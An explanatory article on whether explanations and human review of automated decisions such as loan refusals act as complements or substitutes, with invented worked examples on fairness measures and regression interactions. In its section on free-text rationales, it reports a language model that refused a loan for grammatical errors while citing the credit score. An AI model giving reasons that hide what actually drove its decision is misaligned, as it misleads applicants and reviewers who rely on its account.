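# Explanations and human review in high-stakes automated decisions: complements or substitutes?

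## What are explanations and human review meant to do in an automated decision?

An automated decision system is software that scores or classifies people and makes or recommends a decision about them. Banks use such systems to grant loans, employers to shortlist candidates, hospitals to rank patients by risk, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and public agencies to check benefit claims. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject. These systems make mistakes and are often hard for outsiders to understand, so regulators and researchers commonly recommend two safeguards, explanations and human review. An explanation is information about why the system gave an output. In human review, a person called the reviewer examines an automated decision before or after it takes effect and can change it.

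People who recommend both explanations and human review usually treat them as complements, because the explanation gives the reviewer something to check and review gives the decision subject someone who can act on the explanation. Whether they are complements may depend on the kind of explanation, the form of review and the outcome one cares about.

### One loan application, from data to appeal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a £5,000 loan. The bank first collects data. Bank of Scotland's *Making sense of credit scoring*, a 2020 customer booklet, lists three sources: the application form, the applicant's record with the bank, and her history at a credit reference agency, which pools borrowing records from many lenders. Errors can enter before any scoring happens, for instance if the agency has filed a stranger's unpaid debt under her name.

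The software then gives each piece of information points, based on statistical analysis of how past borrowers repaid, and adds them up. The bank will generally lend to people whose total reaches a threshold. Lenders set different thresholds, so the same woman can fail at one bank and pass at another. Lenders apply policy rules alongside the score. The British bank first direct, for example, tells customers in *Credit scoring* that it may decline someone with a poor record of managing credit.

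A low score can lead to an immediate refusal with no staff involved, while a score near the threshold may go to an underwriter. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, uses the term "gray band" for this zone. This is the first point at which human review and an explanation can enter the decision, since the bank may show the underwriter either the total score alone or the total with a breakdown.

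The bank then sends its notice, which is the applicant's first chance to learn why. The bank has to choose which reasons to include, and the choice depends partly on whom it compares her with. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare her, factor by factor, with people who narrowly passed. Suppose the threshold is 300 and she scored 260: 80 points for repayment history, 70 for income, 60 for length of residence and 50 for time in her job. People who narrowly passed averaged 110, 85, 55 and 52. Her largest shortfall is the 30 points on repayment history, so that reason comes first. The bureau also accepts a comparison with all applicants. If they average 115 for repayment history and 110 for income, she falls 35 points short on the first and 40 on the second, so income comes first. Both notices would describe her score accurately, but she would probably try to fix different things depending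 on which one she received.

Notices also differ in how much they disclose. The bank first direct promises to give the principal reason for a refusal, which may be simply that the applicant did not pass the credit score. The sample letter for score-based refusals in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists factors such as "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient bank references". An applicant can dispute a factor like these, but she can do very little if she learns only that her score was too low.

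Finally, she can appeal. The British advice service National Debtline says she can ask the lender for a manual review if the refusal was purely computerised, though she may have to supply extra information. Bank of Scotland warns that it is very unlikely to change its decision without new information. The appeal therefore depends largely on whether the notice told her what information to provide. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) likewise argues that people need explanations to make a solid case against an automated decision.

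Once the bank has records of many decisions, an auditor can also look for patterns that no single file would reveal. The auditor checks the system as a whole and may work inside or outside the bank.

### Kinds of explanation

Factor weights show how much each input pushed the result up or down. For the woman above, the output might be "Repayment history −30, income −15, time in job −2, length of residence +5." A points system gives these figures by subtraction. For a more complicated model, analysts have to estimate them with methods such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of a single prediction. The usual readers are reviewers and data scientists. A reviewer who sees a heavy weight on postcode, for example, may suspect a proxy feature, a factor that correlates with a protected characteristic such as race without being one itself.

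In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed the counterfactual explanation for the decision subject. It describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result: "Your income was £30,000; at £45,000 we would have offered you the loan." They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, none of which requires explaining the model's internal logic. The ideal version names the smallest sufficient change, but Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always the most helpful one, because some facts are hard or impossible to change. A lender can offer several counterfactuals.

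Some explanations cite a similar past case from the model's training data: "An earlier customer with similar income and debts missed four payments in her first year." Reviewers and decision subjects can understand this without knowing statistics. But one case doesn't show how many other similar customers repaid in full.

A free-text rationale explains a decision in ordinary prose, such as "Her employment is stable, but her credit score is too low to approve the loan." Two different processes can produce that sentence. In one, used in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a language model receives a counterfactual and puts it into words. In the other, the language model makes the decision itself and then writes its reasons, which may omit what actually influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that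 refused a loan application full of added grammatical errors, citing the credit score, but approved a version in flawless English.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects the actual reasons for the output. Faithfulness matters for every kind of explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that, without it, a lender could disclose an innocuous factor for denying credit when the true basis was a protected characteristic.

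Finally, some explanations summarise how the model treats different groups: "The system approved 50% of applicants in group A and 37.5% in group B." These suit auditors best. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) also describes a version for decision subjects, which gives outcome statistics for people of the same age, gender, income level or occupation. An applicant can't learn from either version what in her own file counted against her.

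The same content may need a different form for each reader. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians want to inspect each factor's contribution, while patients need accessible wording that does not alarm them.

### Forms of human review

The most demanding arrangement has a person review every case. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without them. They compare a supervisor who can step in and redirect an otherwise automatic process to a switch. A required signature is a gate, while a short window for vetoing the result is a switch.

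Human review gates take substantial resources and do not guarantee scrutiny. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, from ceremonial sign-off. It warns that substantive review turns into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much work or the output reads fluently. Reviewers must also be able to change the output. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, define human intervention as mediation by someone with the competence and authority to do so.

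Many organisations save resources by reviewing only flagged cases. The gray band is one kind of flag, and *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes another, in which a language model checks an application against each of a lender's rules and returns "manual review required" for any rule it cannot assess automatically. The choice of trigger therefore determines which cases people review. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, still treats it as an open question when human intervention should begin and which cases should take priority. A flag based on low confidence misses cases in which the system is confident and wrong. For example, the woman with a stranger's debt on her file might score too far below the gray band to be flagged for review.

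Appeals could catch her case, because the person affected by the decision starts the process. But appeals can miss other errors, because a person whom the bank wrongly approves has no motive to complain, and one whom it wrongly refuses may not realise they have grounds to. The possibility of an appeal also doesn't put a person into the original decision. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, a bank that looks at a case only after a customer challenges the decision has no meaningful human involvement in that decision.

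People can monitor an automated system as a whole by examining its results over days or weeks, and then adjust, retrain or redesign it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output before it does harm. They give group fairness as an example of a problem that needs systemic oversight. A reviewer looking at one application cannot see that two groups are refused at different rates. Monitoring can reveal the difference, though usually too late for the people already refused.

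### Fairness between groups

Researchers measure group fairness by comparing rates between groups, and a group gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. Different measures can easily give different results. In an invented example of this, a lender has 200 applicants from each of two groups, and we know who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 90 | 60 |
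| Would repay, refused | 30 | 20 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 15 |
| Would default, refused | 70 | 105 |

Equal selection rates require the lender to approve the same share of each group. It approves 100 of 200 in group A, or 50%, and 75 of 200 in group B, or 37.5%. The gap is 12.5 percentage points.

Equal error rates require that people with the same true outcome face the same chance of a mistake. The lender meets this standard. It wrongly refuses 25% of those who would repay in each group (30 of 120 in group A and 20 of 80 in group B), and wrongly approves 12.5% of those who would default (10 of 80 in group A and 15 of 120 in group B).

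Equal precision compares the share of approved applicants who repay in each group. That share is 90 of 100 in group A, or 90%, and 60 of 75 in group B, or 80%.

The conflict comes from the groups' different repayment rates, 60% in A and 40% in B. Write *p* for the share of a group that would repay, *r* for the share of those people whom the lender refuses, and *a* for the share of defaulters whom it approves. Then

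precision = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

With *r* and *a* the same for both groups, a lower *p* gives a lower precision whenever the lender approves any defaulters. Approving more of group B to close the selection gap would not make the other measures equal. The lender would need to approve 25 more people in group B, but only 20 of those it refused would repay. At best, it would approve all 20, and would then refuse none of group B's good borrowers but still refuse a quarter of group A's.

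A claim that a safeguard "improves fairness" is incomplete without the measure used. Calculating error rates requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders seldom know this because nobody observes it, so anyone calculating error rates has to find or estimate it. Precision requires repayment outcomes only for approved applicants, which the lender can see, and selection rates don't require repayment outcomes.

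### Perceived fairness

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal fairness, which statistics can capture, from perceived fairness, which is how fair people consider a decision or procedure. Researchers measure this subjective attitude with psychological scales. If a bank rewrote all its refusal letters, its customers might feel better treated, but every count in the table above would stay the same. Applicants cannot see those counts, only their own decision and letter.

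*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) takes four parts of perceived fairness from research on human decision-makers: people's views of the outcome, the process, the information they received and how others treated them. The informational and procedural parts bear most directly on explanations and human review. Informational fairness concerns whether the decision subject was told enough. Binns and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate their agreement with "I understand the process by which the decision was made." Procedural fairness concerns whether the process was right, and questionnaires about it cover such things as whether people had a voice, whether the rules applied consistently to everyone, and whether someone could correct a mistake. For this part, Binns and colleagues used the statement "The decision-making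 process was fair."

An explanation most clearly serves the informational part, and a reviewer or an appeal the procedural part. But a detailed explanation can also affect the procedural part by showing an applicant a process that she then considers unfair.

### Relying too much or too little

A reviewer who sees the system's recommendation may follow it when it is wrong (overreliance) or override it when it is right (underreliance). Automation bias leads to overreliance because people give an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves and look less hard for other evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites flight crews who cross-checked their instruments less when an automated aid was present. Gaube and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" for avoiding both errors, so that the reviewer intervenes on faulty outputs and leaves sound ones alone.

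The accuracy of the final decisions depends on how many wrong recommendations the reviewer follows and how many correct ones she overrides. Suppose a system recommends approval or refusal in 100 cases and is wrong in 20. The reviewer corrects 5 of the 20 mistakes and follows the other 15. She also overrides 8 of the 80 correct recommendations. The final decisions contain 15 + 8 = 23 errors, three more than the system would have made alone. An explanation makes this reviewer more accurate only if it increases the number of mistakes she corrects minus the number of correct recommendations she overrides.

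## What would it mean for the two to be complements?

Most experts who have considered the question think explanations and human review should be used together. *AI Explainability*, a 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review article produced with the consultancy BCG, reports that 77% of a panel of 30 AI experts disagreed or strongly disagreed with the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." Oversight is slightly broader than human review, since it also covers monitoring a whole system, and explainability means that people can get understandable explanations of what a system decided. One panellist, Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology group e&, called the two "complementary forces rather than substitutes".

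The panellists' reasons support different conclusions. Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M said that effective oversight relies on explainability, and Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that people who can't see how a system reaches its conclusions end up rubber-stamping them. Another panellist, Chow, argued that adding oversight may increase the need for explanations. Others said that the two have different uses. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, an organisation that works on auditing AI, said that they serve "immensely different purposes" and so can't replace each other. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW said that explanations also help developers to debug systems and regulators to check compliance.

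A few panellists had doubts about explanations themselves. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that AI systems have become about as complex as the human brain. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thinks overseers generally need explanations. But she said that explanations are sometimes impossible and that strong oversight and expertise then matter most, which comes close to treating review as a substitute for explanations.

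The vote shows what well-informed people believe, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when a bank adds explanations to its review process, because the panellists gave opinions rather than measurements. The wording also made the statement easy to reject. Anyone who thinks effective oversight requires explanations will reject it almost automatically. A panellist who rejects it is committed only to the view that review doesn't make explanations less useful, and may think that review makes them more useful or makes no difference.

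### Are explanations needed at all?

One challenge to the panel's view comes from law. Kontiainen, Koulu and Sankari (2022), in *Research agenda for algorithmic fairness studies*, describe a line of legal thought that values human decision-makers for their own sake, because people can question a rule morally or use discretion. On this view, if a court let software sentence a defendant, explaining the software's output wouldn't fix the problem, because the defendant still wouldn't have had a human judge. It implies that some decisions should never be automated, however good the explanations are.

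This is a strong argument against offering an explanation in place of a person, but it has less force once a person is involved. A judge who approves whatever a risk score suggests has hardly exercised moral judgement, and Kontiainen and colleagues themselves warn that human involvement can remain nominal. Seeing why the score is high at least gives the judge something to question, so someone who values human judgement for its own sake could still want explanations as a means to it.

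Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues more broadly that there is never an ethical need for the explanations current methods can provide. The argument applies only to methods such as SHAP, which explain single outputs of a model that nobody can read directly, and not to simple points systems.

Robbins separates outputs that someone can check independently from outputs that nobody can. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will take a biopsy, which settles the matter. The doctor gains no further control by learning that the software reacted to the shape of the mole's edge. But no test can confirm that a job applicant is a "good candidate". Hiring committees reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, and even if the new employee does well, the committee may have turned down someone better. People can only judge such a choice by evaluating the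 considerations behind it, so an accurate explanation would be valuable.

Robbins objects that nobody can tell whether the explanation is accurate. Developers use machine learning to find patterns that people can't put into words, so nobody can check an explanation in words against the pattern itself. Robbins compares producing such an explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to the hiring committee.

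Proxy features make this worse. A reviewer can reject a decision when the explanation shows a proxy she recognises, such as a postcode, but not when the proxy is a combination of factors that nobody has thought to look for.

The biopsy argument doesn't cover every error, however. Doctors take biopsies of moles that look suspicious, so if the software wrongly calls a mole harmless, there may be no biopsy, and the doctor can catch the error only by noticing that something looks wrong. Similarly, banks seldom learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The translation argument is also weaker than it seems, because an explanation can help a reviewer find a real error even if it gets the exact weight of a factor wrong. For example, an explanation might show that an unpaid debt counted heavily against an applicant, and the reviewer might then discover that the debt belongs to someone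 else. The point about unrecognised proxies is harder to answer.

Other philosophers argue that accuracy is what matters. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out their case before replying to it. London (2019) argued that choosing a more explainable but less accurate medical system harms patients, because the system misses diseases and leads to unnecessary tests. Krishnan (2020) added that people can detect discrimination from how outcomes are distributed, without any explanation of the model.

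Buijsman accepts in reply that outcomes matter, but argues that an accurate system often doesn't lead to accurate decisions, because the people who make the final decisions rely on it too little or too much. In one experiment Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, professional recruiters with an 85% accurate system chose worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

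Both experiments support the claim that an accurate system doesn't guarantee an accurate final decision. The hotel result is better evidence that good advice was wasted than that it did harm, since the difference is only 1.6 points. Neither experiment shows that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies, showing people factor weights or counterfactuals has made little or no difference to their performance. The proposed reason is that these explanations don't really explain the system, since people who see them are no better at predicting what it will do. In a few studies, researchers designed explanations to make the system's answer easy to check, and people relied on wrong answers less often.

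That may well be right, but a bank has to choose among the explanations that exist. On those, Buijsman and Robbins agree more than it first appears. Both think current methods mostly fall short, and both would change how organisations use opaque models. Robbins would avoid such models wherever people need to interpret them. Buijsman would use them for different tasks, and cites a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to an employee, who decides without AI assistance. She doesn't use the software's scores, so explaining them to her wouldn't help her decide.

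### The economists' definition

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "complementary". *The Other Side of the Coin* (2021), an article about mergers, notes that business people often use it for things that don't overlap, such as a company that sells only in North America and one that sells only in Asia. The panellists who called explanations and human review complementary because they serve different purposes were using the word in much the same way.

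Under economists' stricter definition, two activities are complements if doing more of one increases the benefit of doing more of the other. Mathematicians call a function with this property supermodular. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied the definition to how firms organise production. For example, a factory that makes many products in small batches benefits more from machines that are quick to reset, and having such machines makes small batches more worthwhile. Clough, in a post for the Strategic Management Society, traces the formal version to their 1990 work and to an earlier paper by Milgrom and Weber.

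The definition is simple when each safeguard is either present or absent. Let *Y* be the outcome, measured so that higher is better. Explanations and review are complements if

*Y*(both) − *Y*(review only) > *Y*(explanation only) − *Y*(neither).

The left side is what explanations add when there is review, and the right side is what they add without it. The left side minus the right side is the interaction effect, which a regression can estimate as a single coefficient. The safeguards are complements if it is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If it is zero, their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects.

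Rearranging the inequality gives

*Y*(both) − *Y*(explanation only) > *Y*(review only) − *Y*(neither).

Complementarity runs in both directions, because swapping the two safeguards leaves the condition unchanged. If explanations make review more useful by some amount, review makes explanations more useful by the same amount.

Explanations and review can serve different purposes without being complements. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 400 people a year, and *Y* is the number of them who eventually get their loan. With review alone, staff overturn 100 of the refusals. With explanations alone, 40 people learn from their letters that the lender has a fact wrong, reapply with the right details and get the loan. The safeguards work in different ways, since one relies on staff and the other on customers.

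Suppose the lender introduces both. If 140 people get their loans, explanations add 40 with or without review, so the interaction is zero. If staff and customers catch some of the same mistakes, the total might be only 120. Explanations then add 20 with review, so the interaction is −20 and the safeguards are substitutes, although the lender still does better with both than with either alone. A total of 170 would make the interaction +30 and the safeguards complements. The safeguards serve different purposes in all three cases, so that difference alone doesn't make them complements.

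Gupta's remark about rubber stamps points to a better argument for expecting complements. To correct a mistake, someone has to notice it and have the power to change the decision. An explanation can help people notice mistakes, and review provides the power to change the decision. If a correction needs both safeguards, either one alone will achieve little. But reviewers notice some mistakes without an explanation, and an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The size of the interaction, and even its sign, therefore has to be estimated from data.

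### Human-AI complementarity is something else

Researchers also use "human-AI complementarity" to mean that a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. TechTarget's *Humans and AI* quotes Michelle Vaccaro, a doctoral student at MIT, describing such synergy as "surprisingly rare" in a study she worked on. In most cases, people or AI alone did better than the two together.

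A team can fail this standard even when explanations and review are complements. In the earlier example, the system makes 20 errors in 100 cases, and the reviewer's interventions raise the total to 23. Suppose she would make 30 errors if she decided every case without the system, and explanations lower the joint total to 21. Explanations prevent two errors when she reviews the decisions and none when she doesn't, so explanations and review are complements. But the team still makes one more error than the system alone, so a bank that cared only about accuracy should drop both the reviewer and the explanations.

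A team could also beat each of its members without explanations contributing anything, as it would if it made 15 errors both with and without them. A study therefore can't show whether explanations and review are complements by comparing teams with people or software alone. It has to compare the results of review with and without explanations.

### When only a reviewer can act on an explanation

Suppose that a bank's software makes final decisions, with no review and no appeal. The bank then starts attaching an explanation to each one. Applicants may understand their refusals better, but every refusal stands, because nobody who reads the explanation can change the decision. For any outcome that depends only on the decisions, such as the number of errors or the group gap,

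*Y*(explanation only) = *Y*(neither).

The right side of the economists' inequality is then zero, and the interaction effect reduces to

*Y*(both) − *Y*(review only).

In this special case, the interaction is the effect of explanations on reviewed decisions, which makes it much easier to study. A factorial experiment would normally need all four combinations of the two safeguards, but here researchers can leave out the two without review because they already know explanations have no effect there. An experiment that gives explanations to only some reviewers is enough.

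The special case also changes what "substitutes" means. People usually call two things substitutes when one can do the other's job, but an explanation that nobody can act on can't do a reviewer's job. A negative interaction here would mean that explanations make reviewed decisions worse, perhaps by persuading reviewers to accept bad recommendations.

None of this applies to perceived fairness, which an explanation can affect even when nobody can change the decision. Researchers who study perceptions therefore need to include all four combinations: explanation only, human review only, both, and neither.

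### A lender with two groups of applicants

Whether the two are complements can also depend on which outcome is measured, even within the same set of decisions. In another invented example, a lender has 2,000 qualified applicants in group A and 2,000 in group B. Its model wrongly rejects 160 in A and 280 in B. The example leaves out unqualified applicants and assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct approval.

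Reviewers working without explanations restore 25% of the wrongly rejected applicants in each group. With explanations, they restore 40% in group A but 25% in group B. The results differ because the two groups' errors have different causes. In group A, many errors come from faulty records. If an explanation shows that one unpaid debt decided the case, the reviewer knows to check that debt and can find that it isn't the applicant's.

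In group B the errors come from a proxy feature. Perhaps the model lowers the scores of people who haven't lived at their current address for long, and group B includes many recent arrivals who repay reliably. The explanation reads "Length of residence −20". Length of residence is an ordinary factor in credit scoring and the figure is correct, so the reviewer has no obvious reason to object. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* warns of this problem and advises organisations to have people who know to ask whether a clean-looking plot reflects clean behaviour or just a well-constructed proxy.

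| | Wrongly rejected in A | Wrongly rejected in B | Total | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 160 (8.0%) | 280 (14.0%) | 440 | 6.0 points |
| Explanations only | 160 (8.0%) | 280 (14.0%) | 440 | 6.0 points |
| Review only | 120 (6.0%) | 210 (10.5%) | 330 | 4.5 points |
| Both | 96 (4.8%) | 210 (10.5%) | 306 | 5.7 points |

The safeguards are complements for accuracy, since explanations remove 24 errors when there is review and none when there isn't. By the economists' definition, they are substitutes in their effect on the group gap, because explanations widen it by 1.2 points with review and don't change it without review.

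Adding explanations to review gets loans for 24 more qualified applicants in group A, while the number wrongly rejected in group B stays at 210. Someone who cares about how many people suffer an error will therefore prefer both safeguards, but someone who thinks qualified applicants should face the same risk of error whatever their group may prefer review alone. If fairness is judged by the ratio of the two groups' error rates, the lender is less fair with both safeguards than with neither, because group B's error rate is 1.75 times group A's with no safeguards or with review alone, and about 2.2 times with both.

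The result depends on what the explanations reveal. If they had raised the share restored to 40% in group B and left it at 25% in group A, the lender would have made 288 errors in total, with a gap of 2.4 points. Explanations and review would then have been complements on both measures.

### Appeals and repairs to the model

The special case fails when someone other than the reviewer can act on an explanation. The most familiar example is an applicant who appeals. Buijsman points out that an applicant may accept every fact in her file and still object to the reasoning, but only if she knows what it was. An explanation can therefore change decisions even at a bank that doesn't review them before issuing them. It may not change many, because, as Kontiainen and colleagues note, relying on explanations places a burden on the individual.

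Suppose that explanations allow one in twenty of the qualified applicants who are still rejected to win an appeal, and that nobody wins one without an explanation. Without review, explanations now remove 22 of the lender's errors, reducing the total from 440 to 418. With review, they remove about 39, reducing it from 330 to about 291. The interaction is the difference between these two reductions, about 17. A researcher who overlooked appeals and compared only the two arrangements with review would report an interaction of about 39, more than twice the true one.

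Developers can also use explanations to repair the model. A developer who collects thousands of them may notice that length of residence keeps lowering the scores of reliable borrowers in group B. But Buijsman notes that developers have few ways to fix a specific fault beyond retraining the model on more or different data. They can also diagnose some faults without explanations. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, the similar colour and shape made the cause fairly obvious.

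Suppose the lender's developers succeed, and the repaired model wrongly rejects 160 people in each group. Explanations alone then cut the total from 440 to 320 and close the gap between the groups. If reviewers with explanations then restore 40% of the wrongly rejected applicants in each group, the two safeguards together leave 192 errors and no gap. Explanations remove 138 errors when there is review and 120 when there isn't, so the safeguards are still complements for accuracy.

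Explanations and review are also still substitutes for narrowing the group gap. Explanations narrow it by 6 points without review but by only 4.5 points with review, because review would have closed part of it anyway. The interaction was negative in the original example because explanations helped only group A, whereas here it is negative because explanations close the gap and there is nothing left for review to narrow. A lender can't distinguish these situations by the sign of the interaction alone, so it also needs to know the size of the gap under each of the four arrangements.

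## How does a regression estimate the interaction?

Researchers usually estimate an interaction effect with a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from other variables. A computer picks the coefficients that bring the predictions as close as possible to the data. For explanations and human review, the equation is

*Y* = b₀ + b₁*X* + b₂*H* + b₃*XH* + error.

*Y* is the outcome of one case. *X* equals 1 if the case comes with an explanation and 0 otherwise, and *H* equals 1 if a person reviews the case and 0 otherwise. The product *XH* equals 1 only when the case has both safeguards. The error covers everything else that affects the outcome.

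The best data for this come from a factorial experiment, in which researchers randomly assign cases to neither safeguard, explanations only, review only, or both. Statisticians developed such experiments for agriculture. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces how medicine adopted them and describes one programme that comes close to the present question. In each of its trials, researchers randomly assigned about 130 NHS trusts to usual or enhanced audit reports, and to usual or enhanced staff support. The researchers thought an interaction was plausible and planned the sample to allow for one.

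### From four averages to four coefficients

Suppose that faulty records have led a lender's software to refuse many good applicants. Researchers randomly assign these applicants to the four arrangements and count how many have their loan three months later. Some succeed with no safeguard at all, simply by applying again. The success rates in this invented example are:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
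|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 70% |
| Review | 80% | 93% |

Putting 0 or 1 for *X* and *H* into the equation gives the average in each cell:

*Y*(neither) = b₀
*Y*(explanation only) = b₀ + b₁
*Y*(review only) = b₀ + b₂
*Y*(both) = b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃

The first line gives b₀ = 50. Subtracting it from the next two gives b₁ = 70 − 50 = 20 and b₂ = 80 − 50 = 30. The last line then gives b₃ = 93 − 50 − 20 − 30 = −7. Written in terms of the averages,

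b₃ = [*Y*(both) − *Y*(review only)] − [*Y*(explanation only) − *Y*(neither)].

Explanations add 13 points with review and 20 without it, so b₃ is 13 − 20 = −7 points. This is the interaction effect from the economists' definition, and because it is negative, explanations and review are substitutes here.

A study that leaves out some of the cells can estimate b₃ only by making an assumption. In the parole experiment *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people made decisions alone, with an AI system, or with an AI system and fairness explanations. A person took part in every condition, so *H* was always 1. The average usability score was 72.8 with the AI system and 65.2 with the system and explanations. The difference of −7.6 points estimates b₁ + b₃, the effect of explanations when a person decides. If explanations have no effect on an outcome without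 review, b₁ is zero for that outcome and the same comparison estimates b₃.

### What b₁ measures

The coefficient b₁ is the effect of explanations only when *H* equals 0, that is, without review. In the example this effect is 20 points, whereas the average effect of explanations across both levels of review is (20 + 13)/2 = 16.5 points.

The difference can change a study's conclusion. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a published regression on how hospitals learn from safety incidents. Small hospitals were coded 0 and large ones 1. The coefficient on leadership was roughly +1, and its interaction with hospital size was roughly −1. By the commenter's account, the researchers concluded that leadership mattered everywhere, and more in small hospitals. But the estimated effect in large hospitals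 was about 1 − 1 = 0.

b₁ is even harder to interpret in survey data. If customers rate the human review they received from 1 to 7, b₁ is the effect of explanations for a customer who rated it 0, which is not on the scale.

Researchers can get the average effect by recoding the variables before running the regression. One method is centring, which subtracts each variable's average, so that in a balanced experiment "absent" becomes −0.5 and "present" becomes 0.5. Zero then lies halfway between no review and review, so the coefficient on *X* becomes the average effect. Effect coding uses −1 and 1, which also puts zero in the middle but makes the coefficients smaller, because moving from absent to present is a step of two.

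| Coding | Coefficient on *X* | Coefficient on *H* | Coefficient on *XH* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 20 | 30 | −7 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 16.5 | 26.5 | −7 |
| −1 and 1 | 8.25 | 13.25 | −1.75 |

All three rows describe the same four averages and give the same predictions. Frank Yates, who set out the standard definitions in the 1930s, halved the difference of differences, which would make the interaction −3.5. Readers therefore have to check the coding before comparing interactions from two papers.

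If a lender reviews only 10% of refusals, it can subtract 0.1 from *H* instead of 0.5, so that the coefficient on *X* is the average effect for that lender, 20 − 0.7 = 19.3 points. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) recommends shifting the variables to match the weights that matter in context.

### The sign can depend on the scale

So far the effects have been differences in percentage points. For yes-or-no outcomes, many researchers instead use a logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

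| | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Explanation only | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Review only | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Both | 93% | 13.29 | 2.59 |

On the log-odds scale, b₃ = 2.59 − 1.39 − 0.85 + 0.00 = +0.35. Explanations and review are therefore complements in log-odds, although they are substitutes in percentage points for the same four success rates.

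The two scales give different answers because "no interaction" means something different on each. In percentage points, it means the separate gains of 20 and 30 add up, which would take the success rate to 100%. In log-odds, it means the odds multiply to 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, which is a success rate of 90.3%. The actual rate of 93% is below the first figure and above the second. The safeguards could never have been complements in percentage points, because more than 100% of applicants would have had to succeed.

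With ratios, the result also depends on whether one counts loans granted or loans still refused. Explanations raise the number of loans granted by 40% without review (from 50 to 70) but by only 16% with it (from 80 to 93), so explanations and review appear to be substitutes. They appear to be complements if one counts loans still refused, which explanations cut by 40% without review (from 50 to 30) and by 65% with it (from 20 to 7).

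This also happens with real data. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use figures on lung cancer, asbestos and smoking in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. Asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 among non-smokers and by 4.7 among smokers, so the interaction is negative on a ratio scale. But asbestos added about 6 cases per 1,000 non-smokers and about 36 per 1,000 smokers. A public health agency that could clear asbestos from only some homes would therefore prevent more cancers by starting with smokers' homes, even though the risk ratio is higher for non-smokers.

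The percentage-point scale is usually the right one for decisions about people, because it shows how many of them are affected. If a lender explains 1,000 refusals, 200 more good applicants get loans when it has no reviewers, and 130 more when it has them. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, make the same point about numbers of people at risk, and Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) say that recent work in epidemiology favours the additive scale, partly because of its significance for public health. Practice has been slower to change. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61% assessed an interaction and only one reported it on the additive scale. They attribute this to convenience, since standard software prints the logistic coefficient automatically.

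*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) separates interactions that arise because two things really influence each other from those that arise because a percentage can't go above 100. A psychologist who wants to know whether explanations make reviewers think harder could reasonably prefer the log-odds coefficient, since it might not matter to them that success rates were already near 100%. It does matter to a bank deciding what to pay for, because an applicant who would have got the loan anyway gains nothing from the explanation.

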